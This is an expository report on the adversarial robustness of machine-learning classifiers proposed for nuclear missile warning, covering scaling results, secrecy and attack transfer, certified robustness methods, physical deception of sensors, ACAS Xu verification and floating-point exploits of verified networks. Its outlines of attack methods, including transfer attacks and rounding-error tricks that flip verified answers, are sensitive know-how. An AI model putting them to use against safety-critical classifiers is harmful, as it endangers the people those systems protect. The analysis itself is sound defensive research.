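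More computing power improves robustness, but with diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they predicted that CIFAR-10 robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed, but the researchers did not expect them to remove the ceiling.

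To explain the ceiling, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best model. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the model got right, their average accuracy across both groups of images was about 90%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that the attack had changed 727 of the 2,629 images so much that the original label no longer fitted.

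Some errors on altered photographs are reasonable, such as answering "deer" when a picture of a horse has been changed to look like one. But a warning classifier that dismisses a missile is wrong even if the missile's track looks exactly like a false one. For some flight paths, the sensor data may not contain enough information for any classifier or person to give the right answer, in which case more adversarial training would not help.

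*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), a newer study of text classifiers, measured how much adversarial training it takes to reduce the success rate of one attack to 10%. The number of training examples needed was proportional to *N*⁻⁰·⁴², where *N* is the size of the model, so a model ten times as large needed only about 38% as many, although each round of training took more computation. When the training used a weaker attack, models of every size failed to reach the target, so scale did not make up for preparing against the wrong attack. A warning model would need to be prepared for an attack that a rival state has developed in secret.

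### From photographs to missile tracks

The case for applying this record to missile warning rests on analogy. Northrop's filter is also a learned function, and the public evidence for it comes from tracks that nobody designed to deceive it. If specialists who set out to build attack-resistant models usually failed, a developer with a different main goal would probably also fail against an attacker with the same advantages. The best objections are that a foreign state would lack those advantages because warning models are secret, hard to query and narrow.

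Published attacks often assume full access to the model. A foreign state probably has no copy of a classified American filter, and it cannot feed in trial tracks and read the scores. Without such access, an attack can be much less effective. In the 2018 study, one defence with a claimed accuracy of 80% was 67% accurate against inputs that its developers had built using a different model, but only 30% accurate when Athalye and colleagues attacked it directly.

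Other evidence suggests that secrecy matters less. Nasr and colleagues broke one defence, which relied on hidden information, 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time once they knew. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence despite limited information and feedback. But all of these attackers could see whether an attempt had worked and try again. A state trying to evade a warning classifier would get much less feedback, and perhaps none before the strike.

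Without feedback, the state would have to train an imitation, find inputs that fool it, and hope that they also fool the real classifier. Such transfer has happened on RobustBench, where inputs built against one model helped reduce another's score from 71.28% to 64.20% by exposing errors that the standard direct attacks had missed. The state could also train its imitation on detailed data from its own missile flights, using trade press reports about the filter as a guide.

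A defence may add little to the protection that secrecy already provides. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) compared defended and undefended CIFAR-10 models under 12 attacks that did not use the target's inner workings. In one set of results, eight of the ten defence settings improved accuracy by no more than about 15 percentage points against any attack. The other two, both versions of one method, gained up to 35 and 51 points against some attacks but almost nothing against others, and they reduced ordinary accuracy by 8 and 17 points.

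Secrecy therefore makes a successful attack less likely, but how much less is very hard to estimate for a classified system. To rely on it, the defender would need evidence that no employee, contractor or intruder had leaked the model at any time during its service. Cryptographers avoid this difficulty by assuming that the enemy knows the design and keeping secret only a key that users can change, a principle that dates back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A classifier's internal numbers make a poor key because errors often transfer between models, so a trick that worked on the old version may still work after the developer retrains the model.

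Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can look for errors. As outsiders, Tramèr and colleagues found faults in the 13 defences they tested, using code that the developers had published or shared on request. A classified filter gets this scrutiny only if its owner arranges it. The developer's own tests are weak evidence of robustness until independent testers with full access have tried to break the filter.

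A better argument is that a warning model has few inputs. An attacker can adjust all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas Northrop's filter uses dozens of measurements, many of them linked by the physics of flight. In a simple model, a score is the sum of *n* independent measurements, each on the same scale and multiplied by 1/√*n* so that the natural spread of the scores does not depend on *n*. An attacker who can change every measurement by *ε* can shift the score by *n* × *ε*/√*n* = *ε*√*n*. Cutting the number of measurements from 3,072 to 30 therefore reduces the largest possible shift by a factor of about ten.

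But the attacker can make up the difference by changing each measurement ten times as much. The 3% limit for photographs is meant to keep changes hard to see, and a missile designer has no reason to respect it. A state can alter a flight path as much as its engines, fuel and targets allow. So a small set of inputs helps the defender only if physics also keeps the changes small. Evidence for that has to come from studies of missiles and sensors, not from robustness scores for photographs.

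### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography shows that failed attacks can justify a great deal of trust. No one has proved that the most widely used ciphers are secure. Cryptographers trust them partly because experts have publicly tried for years to break them and failed, and partly because of hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. For many schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve one of these problems. If that problem is as hard as assumed, the scheme is secure against every attacker with limited computing power, including those who use methods nobody has thought of.

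Ciphers also have a large margin of safety. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Defences for classifiers have no comparable margin. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not be considered computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. The best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, and cryptographers would consider a cipher broken if an attacker could read that share of the messages.

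Researchers have attacked adversarial training in public for years, as they have trusted ciphers, without overturning its main result. But that result is only that the method gives partial protection against small changes to photographs, and no hardness assumption supports it. A warning model would also need its own record of withstanding attack.

Even trust in cryptography is open to revision. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a well-known hardness assumption about satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It held that solving this problem takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, and a simpler refutation followed within about a month (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). Ciphers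 generally rest on other assumptions, about specific problems such as factoring large numbers, but those are unproved too.

Some of the cryptography that protects the internet has also proved weaker than experts had thought. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found flaws in its underlying mathematics, which had gone unnoticed through years of public scrutiny. According to the statement, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to resist future quantum computers.

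Stronger attacks can also increase trust in whatever survives them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, without affecting any system in production. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that at best such work would produce real confidence in the problems the new schemes depend on. A warning classifier that withstood the same kind of effort would deserve more trust than one tested only by its developer.

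Users of the weakened cryptography can move to the post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A warning centre could switch off a broken filter much faster, though its operators would then have to sort every track unaided. But the centre would first have to learn that the filter was broken. The two companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government, whereas a rival state that found a way past an American warning filter would have strong reason to keep it secret.

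## Certified robustness and the physical deception of sensors

Certified robustness rests on a proof that a model gives the same answer to every input in a limited set. Unlike testing against known attacks, the proof rules out every attack within that set, including any that a rival state has developed in secret. Such proofs are now practical for some image classifiers, but obtaining them greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their main limitation for missile warning is that each set is usually a small region around one recorded input, and an enemy who changes what the sensors observe can produce inputs outside it.

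### What a certificate guarantees

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, defines an input *x* as robust at distance *ε* if:

for every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *ε*, the answer for *x*′ is the same as the answer for *x*.

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one model, one input and one distance. The double bars stand for a norm, a mathematical measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single measurement, and the limit of 8 for photographs, on a scale of 0 to 255, uses this norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

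The choice of norm matters because an attacker need not keep to it. Cullen and colleagues prove a general rule for converting one norm into another. Under this rule, an ℓ2 certificate of radius *r* covers a change of *r* to one measurement, but only *r*/√*d* to each if the attacker changes all *d* measurements equally. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so if each is on a scale of 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an equal change to every value of only about 2.3 steps out of 255.

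Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated distance. This is a lower limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Tests with known attacks cannot provide such a limit. It applies only to the test inputs and to attacks within the stated distance.

### Interval bound propagation

One of the simplest ways to obtain a certificate is interval bound propagation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made it work on larger networks than earlier methods could handle. A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, and usually replaces negative results with zero. Interval bound propagation does the same arithmetic with ranges instead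 of single numbers.

Each measurement *x* starts as the range from *x* − *ε* to *x* + *ε*. For a weighted sum, the method finds the centre of the new range by applying the sum to the incoming centres. It finds the half-width by multiplying each incoming half-width by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, and adding the results. Where the network replaces negative numbers with zero, the method does the same to both ends of the range. After the last layer, if the lowest score in the chosen class's range is higher than the highest score in every other class's range, no permitted change to the measurements can alter the answer.

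An invented network receives two measurements, 0.6 and 0.2, each of which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. The first unit in its middle layer adds the measurements, giving a result between 0.6 and 1.0. The second subtracts the smaller from the larger, giving a result between 0.2 and 0.6. The network adds these two results and answers "missile" if the total exceeds 0.7. The total must lie between 0.8 and 1.6, so the answer is certified.

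With a threshold of 0.9, the method would give no certificate even though no attack could succeed, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. The total always equals twice the first measurement and cannot fall below 1.0, but the method allowed for both units being at their lowest together, which would require the second measurement to be low and high at once. The resulting overestimate of the ranges tends to grow from layer to layer, so Gowal and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. Computing the ranges takes about as long as running the network twice.

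### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works with a model of any size or design, whereas interval methods have to trace every layer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee that randomised smoothing can give without further knowledge of the model.

The defender builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, following the usual bell curve, with standard deviation *σ* on each measurement. Suppose the original classifier gives the leading answer with a probability of at least *p*A, and any other answer with a probability of at most *p*B. The new classifier's answer then cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

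*r* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29.

Consider an invented classifier that labels tracks "missile" or "not" from 30 measurements, scaled so that each has a standard deviation of 1 across past tracks. The defender sets *σ* to 0.5 and certifies one track as follows:

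1. Run 100 noisy copies to find the leading answer, which is "missile".
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies. The classifier labels 99,000 of them "missile".
3. Allow for luck in the draw. With 99.9% confidence, *p*A is at least 0.989. There are only two classes, so *p*B is at most 0.011.
4. Compute *r* = (0.5/2)(2.29 + 2.29) = 1.145.

An attacker could change one measurement by up to 1.145 standard deviations, or all 30 by about 0.21 each, without changing the answer from "missile". If 60,000 copies had been classified as "missile", the radius would be 0.12. Even with all 100,000, it would be about 1.9, because a finite number of copies cannot show that *p*A is exactly 1. More noise allows larger radii, but the classifier has to recognise missiles in noisier data.

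The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the observed probability, so any other classifier that fits it does at least as well. When an attacker moves the input by a distance *δ*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among classifiers that label at least a share *p*A of the original cloud "missile", the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. The share it labels "missile" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *δ*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a move of 1 leaves at least 61% of the copies labelled "missile", and the share stays above one half for any move shorter than 1.145.

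A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, 0.1% in this example. That chance comes from the defender's random draws, so the figure still holds under attack. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, 0.1% could mean six or seven false certificates, but the defender could reduce the chance to one in a billion by accepting a slightly smaller radius, about 1.13 instead of 1.145. The defender can therefore achieve a failure probability that low against a deliberate attacker, but only for the narrow claim that the answer does not change within the radius.

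### How many inputs the proofs cover

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six classifiers trained to make proofs easier. They are standard and wider versions of a network called CNN-7, trained on CIFAR-10 or on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The verifier, software that searches for a proof or a counterexample, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per model.

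| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
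| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The standard CIFAR-10 model certified against perturbations of up to 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images. ResNet-18, a modest undefended network in Bunzel's comparison, misclassifies only 7%. The best adversarially trained model does about as well as ResNet-18 on unaltered images, and its accuracy under the best attacks tried is about twice the certified model's guaranteed accuracy. A defender who requires proof of robustness must therefore accept a model that performs far worse on ordinary inputs.

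Progress has been slow at this limit. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018, and eight years of work have added only three or four percentage points. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes part of the difficulty to verifiers being unable to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Developers instead train networks to have narrow ranges, which makes them less accurate. De Palma improved this trade-off by having certifiable networks imitate an adversarially trained one, but still says that making networks certifiable significantly reduces their ordinary performance.

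Smoothing has the same trade-off between distance and coverage. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a method that, with *σ* at 0.5, certifies 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, but only 12.5% at 2.0. Attackers in tests usually change colour values by up to 8/255, and a change of that size to every value amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. At that distance, smoothing certifies only a minority of the images.

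A Lipschitz certificate relies on a limit on how quickly a model's scores can change as its input changes. If "missile" leads by a margin *m*, and the lead can shrink by at most *K* for each unit of distance the input moves, then no change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to a model with two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model's ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, and its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was 22.4%. Smoothing had reached 37% at the same radius in 2019, though each certificate had a small chance of being wrong.

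A warning centre that wanted a certificate for each new track would also need it quickly. Cohen and colleagues' method took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A verifier that ran for its full 1,000 seconds would take more than half the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Lipschitz certificates take milliseconds, but Murray shows that rounding errors can make some of them false. Murray also certified a test set of 500,000 particle-physics records, which resemble a list of track measurements more closely than photographs do. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a small track classifier. Its certified accuracy could also be much better than the figures for photographs, but no public source gives a figure for it.

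### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable near an input, but not that the answer is correct or that the input is free of tampering. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of size *ε* for an input *x* may belong to either the correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence does not indicate whether someone has attacked *x*. They illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so that all its answers have certificates even though most may be wrong.

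The missile warning version is worse because real launches are rare. A filter that labelled every track a false alarm would have a certificate of unlimited radius for every input. With 1,200 false alarms for each real event, its certified accuracy would be 99.9% at any radius, even though it would miss every missile. A developer would have to report certified accuracy for real launches separately.

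An attacker can also obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. In the invented 30-measurement classifier, suppose a missile's normal flight produces a track labelled "missile" with a certified radius of 1.145. An enemy alters the flight enough to move the track by 3, into a region where the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "not". The altered track also gets a certificate of radius 1.145, but for the wrong label. Both certificates are valid because the regions they cover do not overlap.

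The warning centre sees only the altered track. If it knew that the enemy could not have moved the track by more than 1.145, it could conclude that the attack had not changed the label. The label might still be wrong, because the classifier might have misjudged the original track. The centre would also need evidence for the limit on the enemy from another source, such as the physics of missiles and sensors, because the certificate provides none.

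Cullen and colleagues warn that users may take a certificate as proof of security and neglect other protections. An operator who sees a track marked "false, certified" might well give it less attention than one marked "false". Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for errors, so only trusted users should have access to them. They acknowledge the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is a likely result.

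Certificates are safer as evidence during development than as labels on an operator's screen. A developer testing a filter on past launches knows which tracks were real, so a certificate for a correct answer guarantees the same correct answer for every nearby input. If Northrop's proof-of-concept study contained about 83 real launches, certifying 83 correct answers would establish 83 small regions with no misses. Those regions would be better evidence about small changes than the answers alone, but they would not show how the filter handles launches outside them.

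### When an enemy changes the scene

Certificates of this kind assume an attacker who starts from a recorded input and changes it slightly. Physical deception uses real events or emissions instead. If *a* is the enemy's act, *w* is the weather and other conditions, and *h* describes the sensor's physics, then the classifier's input is *x* = *h*(*a*, *w*). The enemy can choose any act within its means, and the resulting *x* may be far from any input the defender has certified.

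An enemy may be able to leave a certified region without deceiving the sensor, simply by choosing a different but unremarkable flight. If the 30 measurements in the invented example were independent, two tracks picked at random would typically be about √60, or 7.7, apart, which is nearly seven times the certified radius of 1.145. The new track might have its own certificate, but a defender could not cover every possible track this way. In 30 dimensions, covering a region with twice the radius takes at least 2³⁰ certified regions, or about a billion. Physics links the measurements of a real missile, so the number would be smaller, but how much smaller depends on the missile and the sensor.

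Some deceptions have no original input from which to measure a distance. If a decoy, an object or event meant to resemble a missile, produces exactly the data that a missile would, its "missile" label can be certified over a large distance and still be wrong. Interference with a sensor may change many measurements at once by large amounts. A missile of an unfamiliar type can cause a similar error without any attempt to deceive, if its track falls in a region where the classifier confidently labels tracks "false".

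Harmless rockets are a harder case because the sensor data can be entirely accurate. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, in north-western Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew high and north through a corridor running from American missile silos in North Dakota to Moscow. Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes before standing down. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

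The Russian sensors had correctly detected a large rocket rising from the direction of Norway. The danger came from the inference that it might be a weapon. A classifier that labeled the detection real would have been right, and a certificate for that answer would have been valid. Dual phenomenology would not have cleared up the confusion either, because an infrared satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a research rocket.

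Early in flight, a rocket carrying instruments and one carrying a warhead can produce the same data. If the inputs are identical, a classifier must give both rockets the same label, however large its certified radius. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a launch notice or the state of relations between the countries, or waiting to see where the rocket goes. Waiting uses up the few minutes that leaders have to decide. An enemy could exploit this ambiguity to cause alarm or to make a real attack look innocent.

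### Certificates for physical changes

Supporters of certification can reply that a proof can cover physical changes instead of small changes to data. A defender can describe a physical change with a few numbers *z*, such as an angle of rotation, and write *T*(*x*, *z*) for the resulting data. The certificate then proves that the answer stays the same for every *z* in a stated range. Rotating a photograph changes most of its colour values, often by far more than 8/255, but one number describes the rotation. With five such numbers, doubling the range of each multiplies the volume to be covered by 2⁵, or 32, instead of a billion.

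This approach works best when a formula describes the change, as it does for rotation. Researchers have extended it to systems with more than one sensor. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies models that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Against rotation, combining the sensors improved certified robustness by 53.23% over models that used one sensor. This is some evidence that feeding several sensors into a single model need not make it easier to fool. But a rotating object changes the data from both sensors in a related way, whereas an enemy might deceive each sensor separately.

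The ranges that current proofs cover can be very small. One VNN-COMP 2026 test, MetaRoom, uses networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object and checks whether the answer stays the same when the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The test converts each movement into a lower and upper limit for every pixel, and these limits also allow many images that no camera movement could produce. A proof over the movement itself would exclude some of those images.

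Weather is harder because no simple formula gives its effect on an image. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that geometric formulas and limits on pixel changes cannot capture such effects, and that some researchers instead use a generative model, a second network trained to produce altered images from a few control numbers. The verifier joins this network to the classifier and checks the classifier's answer for every setting of the control numbers within a range.

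VNN-COMP 2026 includes two tests of this kind. In one, a generative model slants images of handwritten digits. The other tests a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A generative model replaces the camera and produces each image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. Any proof covers only the images the generative model can produce, which may differ from those a real camera would record.

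A warning developer could use a physical simulator of an infrared satellite in the same way. The most useful proof would show that the filter never labels a track false for any missile of a known type launched from a stated area towards stated targets in a stated range of weather. Physics would help to set the ranges, because a missile has to gain enough speed to reach its target. Such a proof would cover far more of what an enemy might do than a certificate for small changes to recorded data. No public source describes one for missile warning. It would be only as reliable as the simulator, which the developer could check against observed launches but not against missiles that a rival has never flown.

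Even with a perfect simulator, the defender would have to decide which acts to simulate. A proof can cover every speed, heading and cloud in its specification, but it cannot show that the specification includes everything an enemy might do. Nobody can write a complete specification, because it would depend on weapons and plans the enemy keeps secret, and perhaps on ideas nobody has had yet. Adding a newly discovered deception closes one gap without revealing how many others remain, and an enemy who learns what the specification covers can look for something it omits. The 1995 launch would not have been on any list of sensor disturbances, because nothing had disturbed the sensors.

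## What formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks teaches

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification for every input the specification covers. A robustness certificate is a narrow example, because its specification requires only that the answer stay the same near one recorded input. Researchers have proved broader claims about a few small neural networks, and much of that work has used the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks suit verification unusually well because they are small, their inputs are physical quantities, and everyone agrees on what a collision is. Even so, when researchers tried to prove the system safe under all its operating conditions, they found collisions.

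### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu helps an aircraft avoid another one, called the intruder. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) explains that systems of this family come from a model of how two aircraft can move, with penalties for near-collisions and needless alerts. The designers did not train the original system on past flights. A computer uses the model to score every advisory in every situation on a grid, and stores the scores in tables. The ACAS Xu tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled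 Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020). Neural networks that approximate the tables need only about 3 megabytes.

The compressed version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, 300 in total. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

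The tables give developers an agreed answer for every point on the grid, which is rare in machine learning. A network can still give a different one. In a simpler system that Julian and Kochenderfer built, the networks matched the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Verification can show whether any of the differences are dangerous.

### How Reluplex proves a property

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a method that could handle networks of this size. They proved, among other properties, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

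To prove this, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in which the intruder is beyond the stated distance but another advisory gets the best score. If the search covers every possibility and finds none, the property holds. If it finds one, the developer gets a specific input that violates the property.

The hidden units make the search difficult. Each one computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is negative. Once a verifier has fixed which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex method solves quickly. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting with the weighted sums and letting units temporarily break the rule about negative numbers. It then repairs the violations one at a time and considers a unit's two cases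 separately only when repairs do not fix the problem, which many units never require.

A small invented network shows what splitting into cases achieves. It receives two measurements, 0.6 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.3. One hidden unit adds the measurements and another subtracts the second from the first. The network answers "missile" if the two results total more than 0.5. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of each unit separately, finds that the sum could be as low as 0.2 and the difference as low as zero, so it cannot rule out a total of 0.2. A verifier that splits on the second unit does better:

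- If the difference is positive, the total is twice the first measurement, which is at least 0.6.
- If the difference is negative, the second unit passes on zero and the total is the sum of the measurements. The first measurement is at least 0.3 and the second is larger, so the total is again at least 0.6.

The answer is therefore always "missile", and the proof is complete.

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu now serve as a standard test. Applying four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each gives 186 checks. Some originally took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. Ladner and colleagues report that the properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

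### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All of these are open-loop properties, meaning each describes a single answer from a network. Julian and Kochenderfer call them "only sanity checks", because a series of reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. A closed-loop proof also covers how the aircraft respond, the network's next advisory a second later, and so on until the encounter ends.

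Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for the full range of speeds and directions. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and at once. Once per simulated second, they checked for a failure, which they defined as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

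They made the problem finite by quantisation, rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. They then divided all the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. By running the networks on the rounded positions, they found which of these earlier positions would have produced the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this step until no earlier position remained, which proved the group unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate. In the second case, they had found a path from a normal start to a collision, and they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

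The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. Another was more worrying because the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different numbers as inputs to a network.

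Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the quantised system, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and any intruder speed in the system's range. It took about 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. When they tried aircraft speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1. The other proof covered a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Neither proof extends to the original networks, although an operator could choose to fly the quantised version.

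Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same favourable assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 failures on average. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, or one failure in about 21 million simulations. A tester who ran one batch with changing altitude would have had roughly a 93% chance of seeing no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, that result would have supported the claim that the failure rate was below one in 500,000. The claim would have been true, but anyone who searched for collisions could still have found them.

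The simulations also missed the danger at higher speeds. In 150 million simulations with changing altitude, no failure involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.1 feet per second. A pilot relying on the simulations might have thought 500 feet per second was safe. A warning centre that tested its filter on random tracks could make the same mistake about a type of flight path, and an enemy could find that type by searching backwards from the filter's errors.

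### What the tools can do in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems. Each tool had a limited time to prove a property or find a counterexample.

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
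| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The best tool solved 94% of the problems. A late bug spoiled the counterexamples Agate submitted, so its 955 errors do not mean it produced 955 false proofs. Some of the other errors may also be invalid counterexamples. Not every tool attempted every problem.

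The networks ranged from about a hundred adjustable numbers to 138 million, compared with 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier, but only 123 of 200 on two image networks that had fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers each but a more complicated design. These tools could easily verify a track classifier the size of an ACAS Xu network if its design were similarly simple.

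Verifiers can also make mistakes. In one test, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. No other tool found a counterexample to ACT's proofs, but the test excluded most images on which known attacks succeed, so it was poorly suited to exposing false proofs. Another test hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN made its only error on that test.

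Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place with no recorded errors. Its correct answers on test problems are good evidence that it works, but that evidence is empirical. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having every verifier produce a proof that other software can check. Such proofs would be a sensible minimum for a nuclear warning system, because its owner would then need to trust only a small checking program.

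### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact numbers. Real computers round after almost every operation, and different chips and software libraries round differently. The effect is usually tiny, but a proof covers every input, including those for which two answers are so nearly tied that rounding could change the result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit rounding error to change a verified network's answer. They dimmed an image until a verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the answer. They then used the verifier to help find the permitted change that came closest to altering it. Finally, they adjusted the pixels at random by less than a millionth of the brightness range until a rounding error changed the answer. They produced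 such images for five standard ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips.

Murray tested a certifier that was itself formally verified and made no rounding errors. For three ordinary image models, Murray searched through unaltered test images that had certificates and found no false certificate at the usual distances. Murray then let an adversary set the model's internal numbers. The adversary added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer they leave large rounding errors. The altered model was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates on the other two models.

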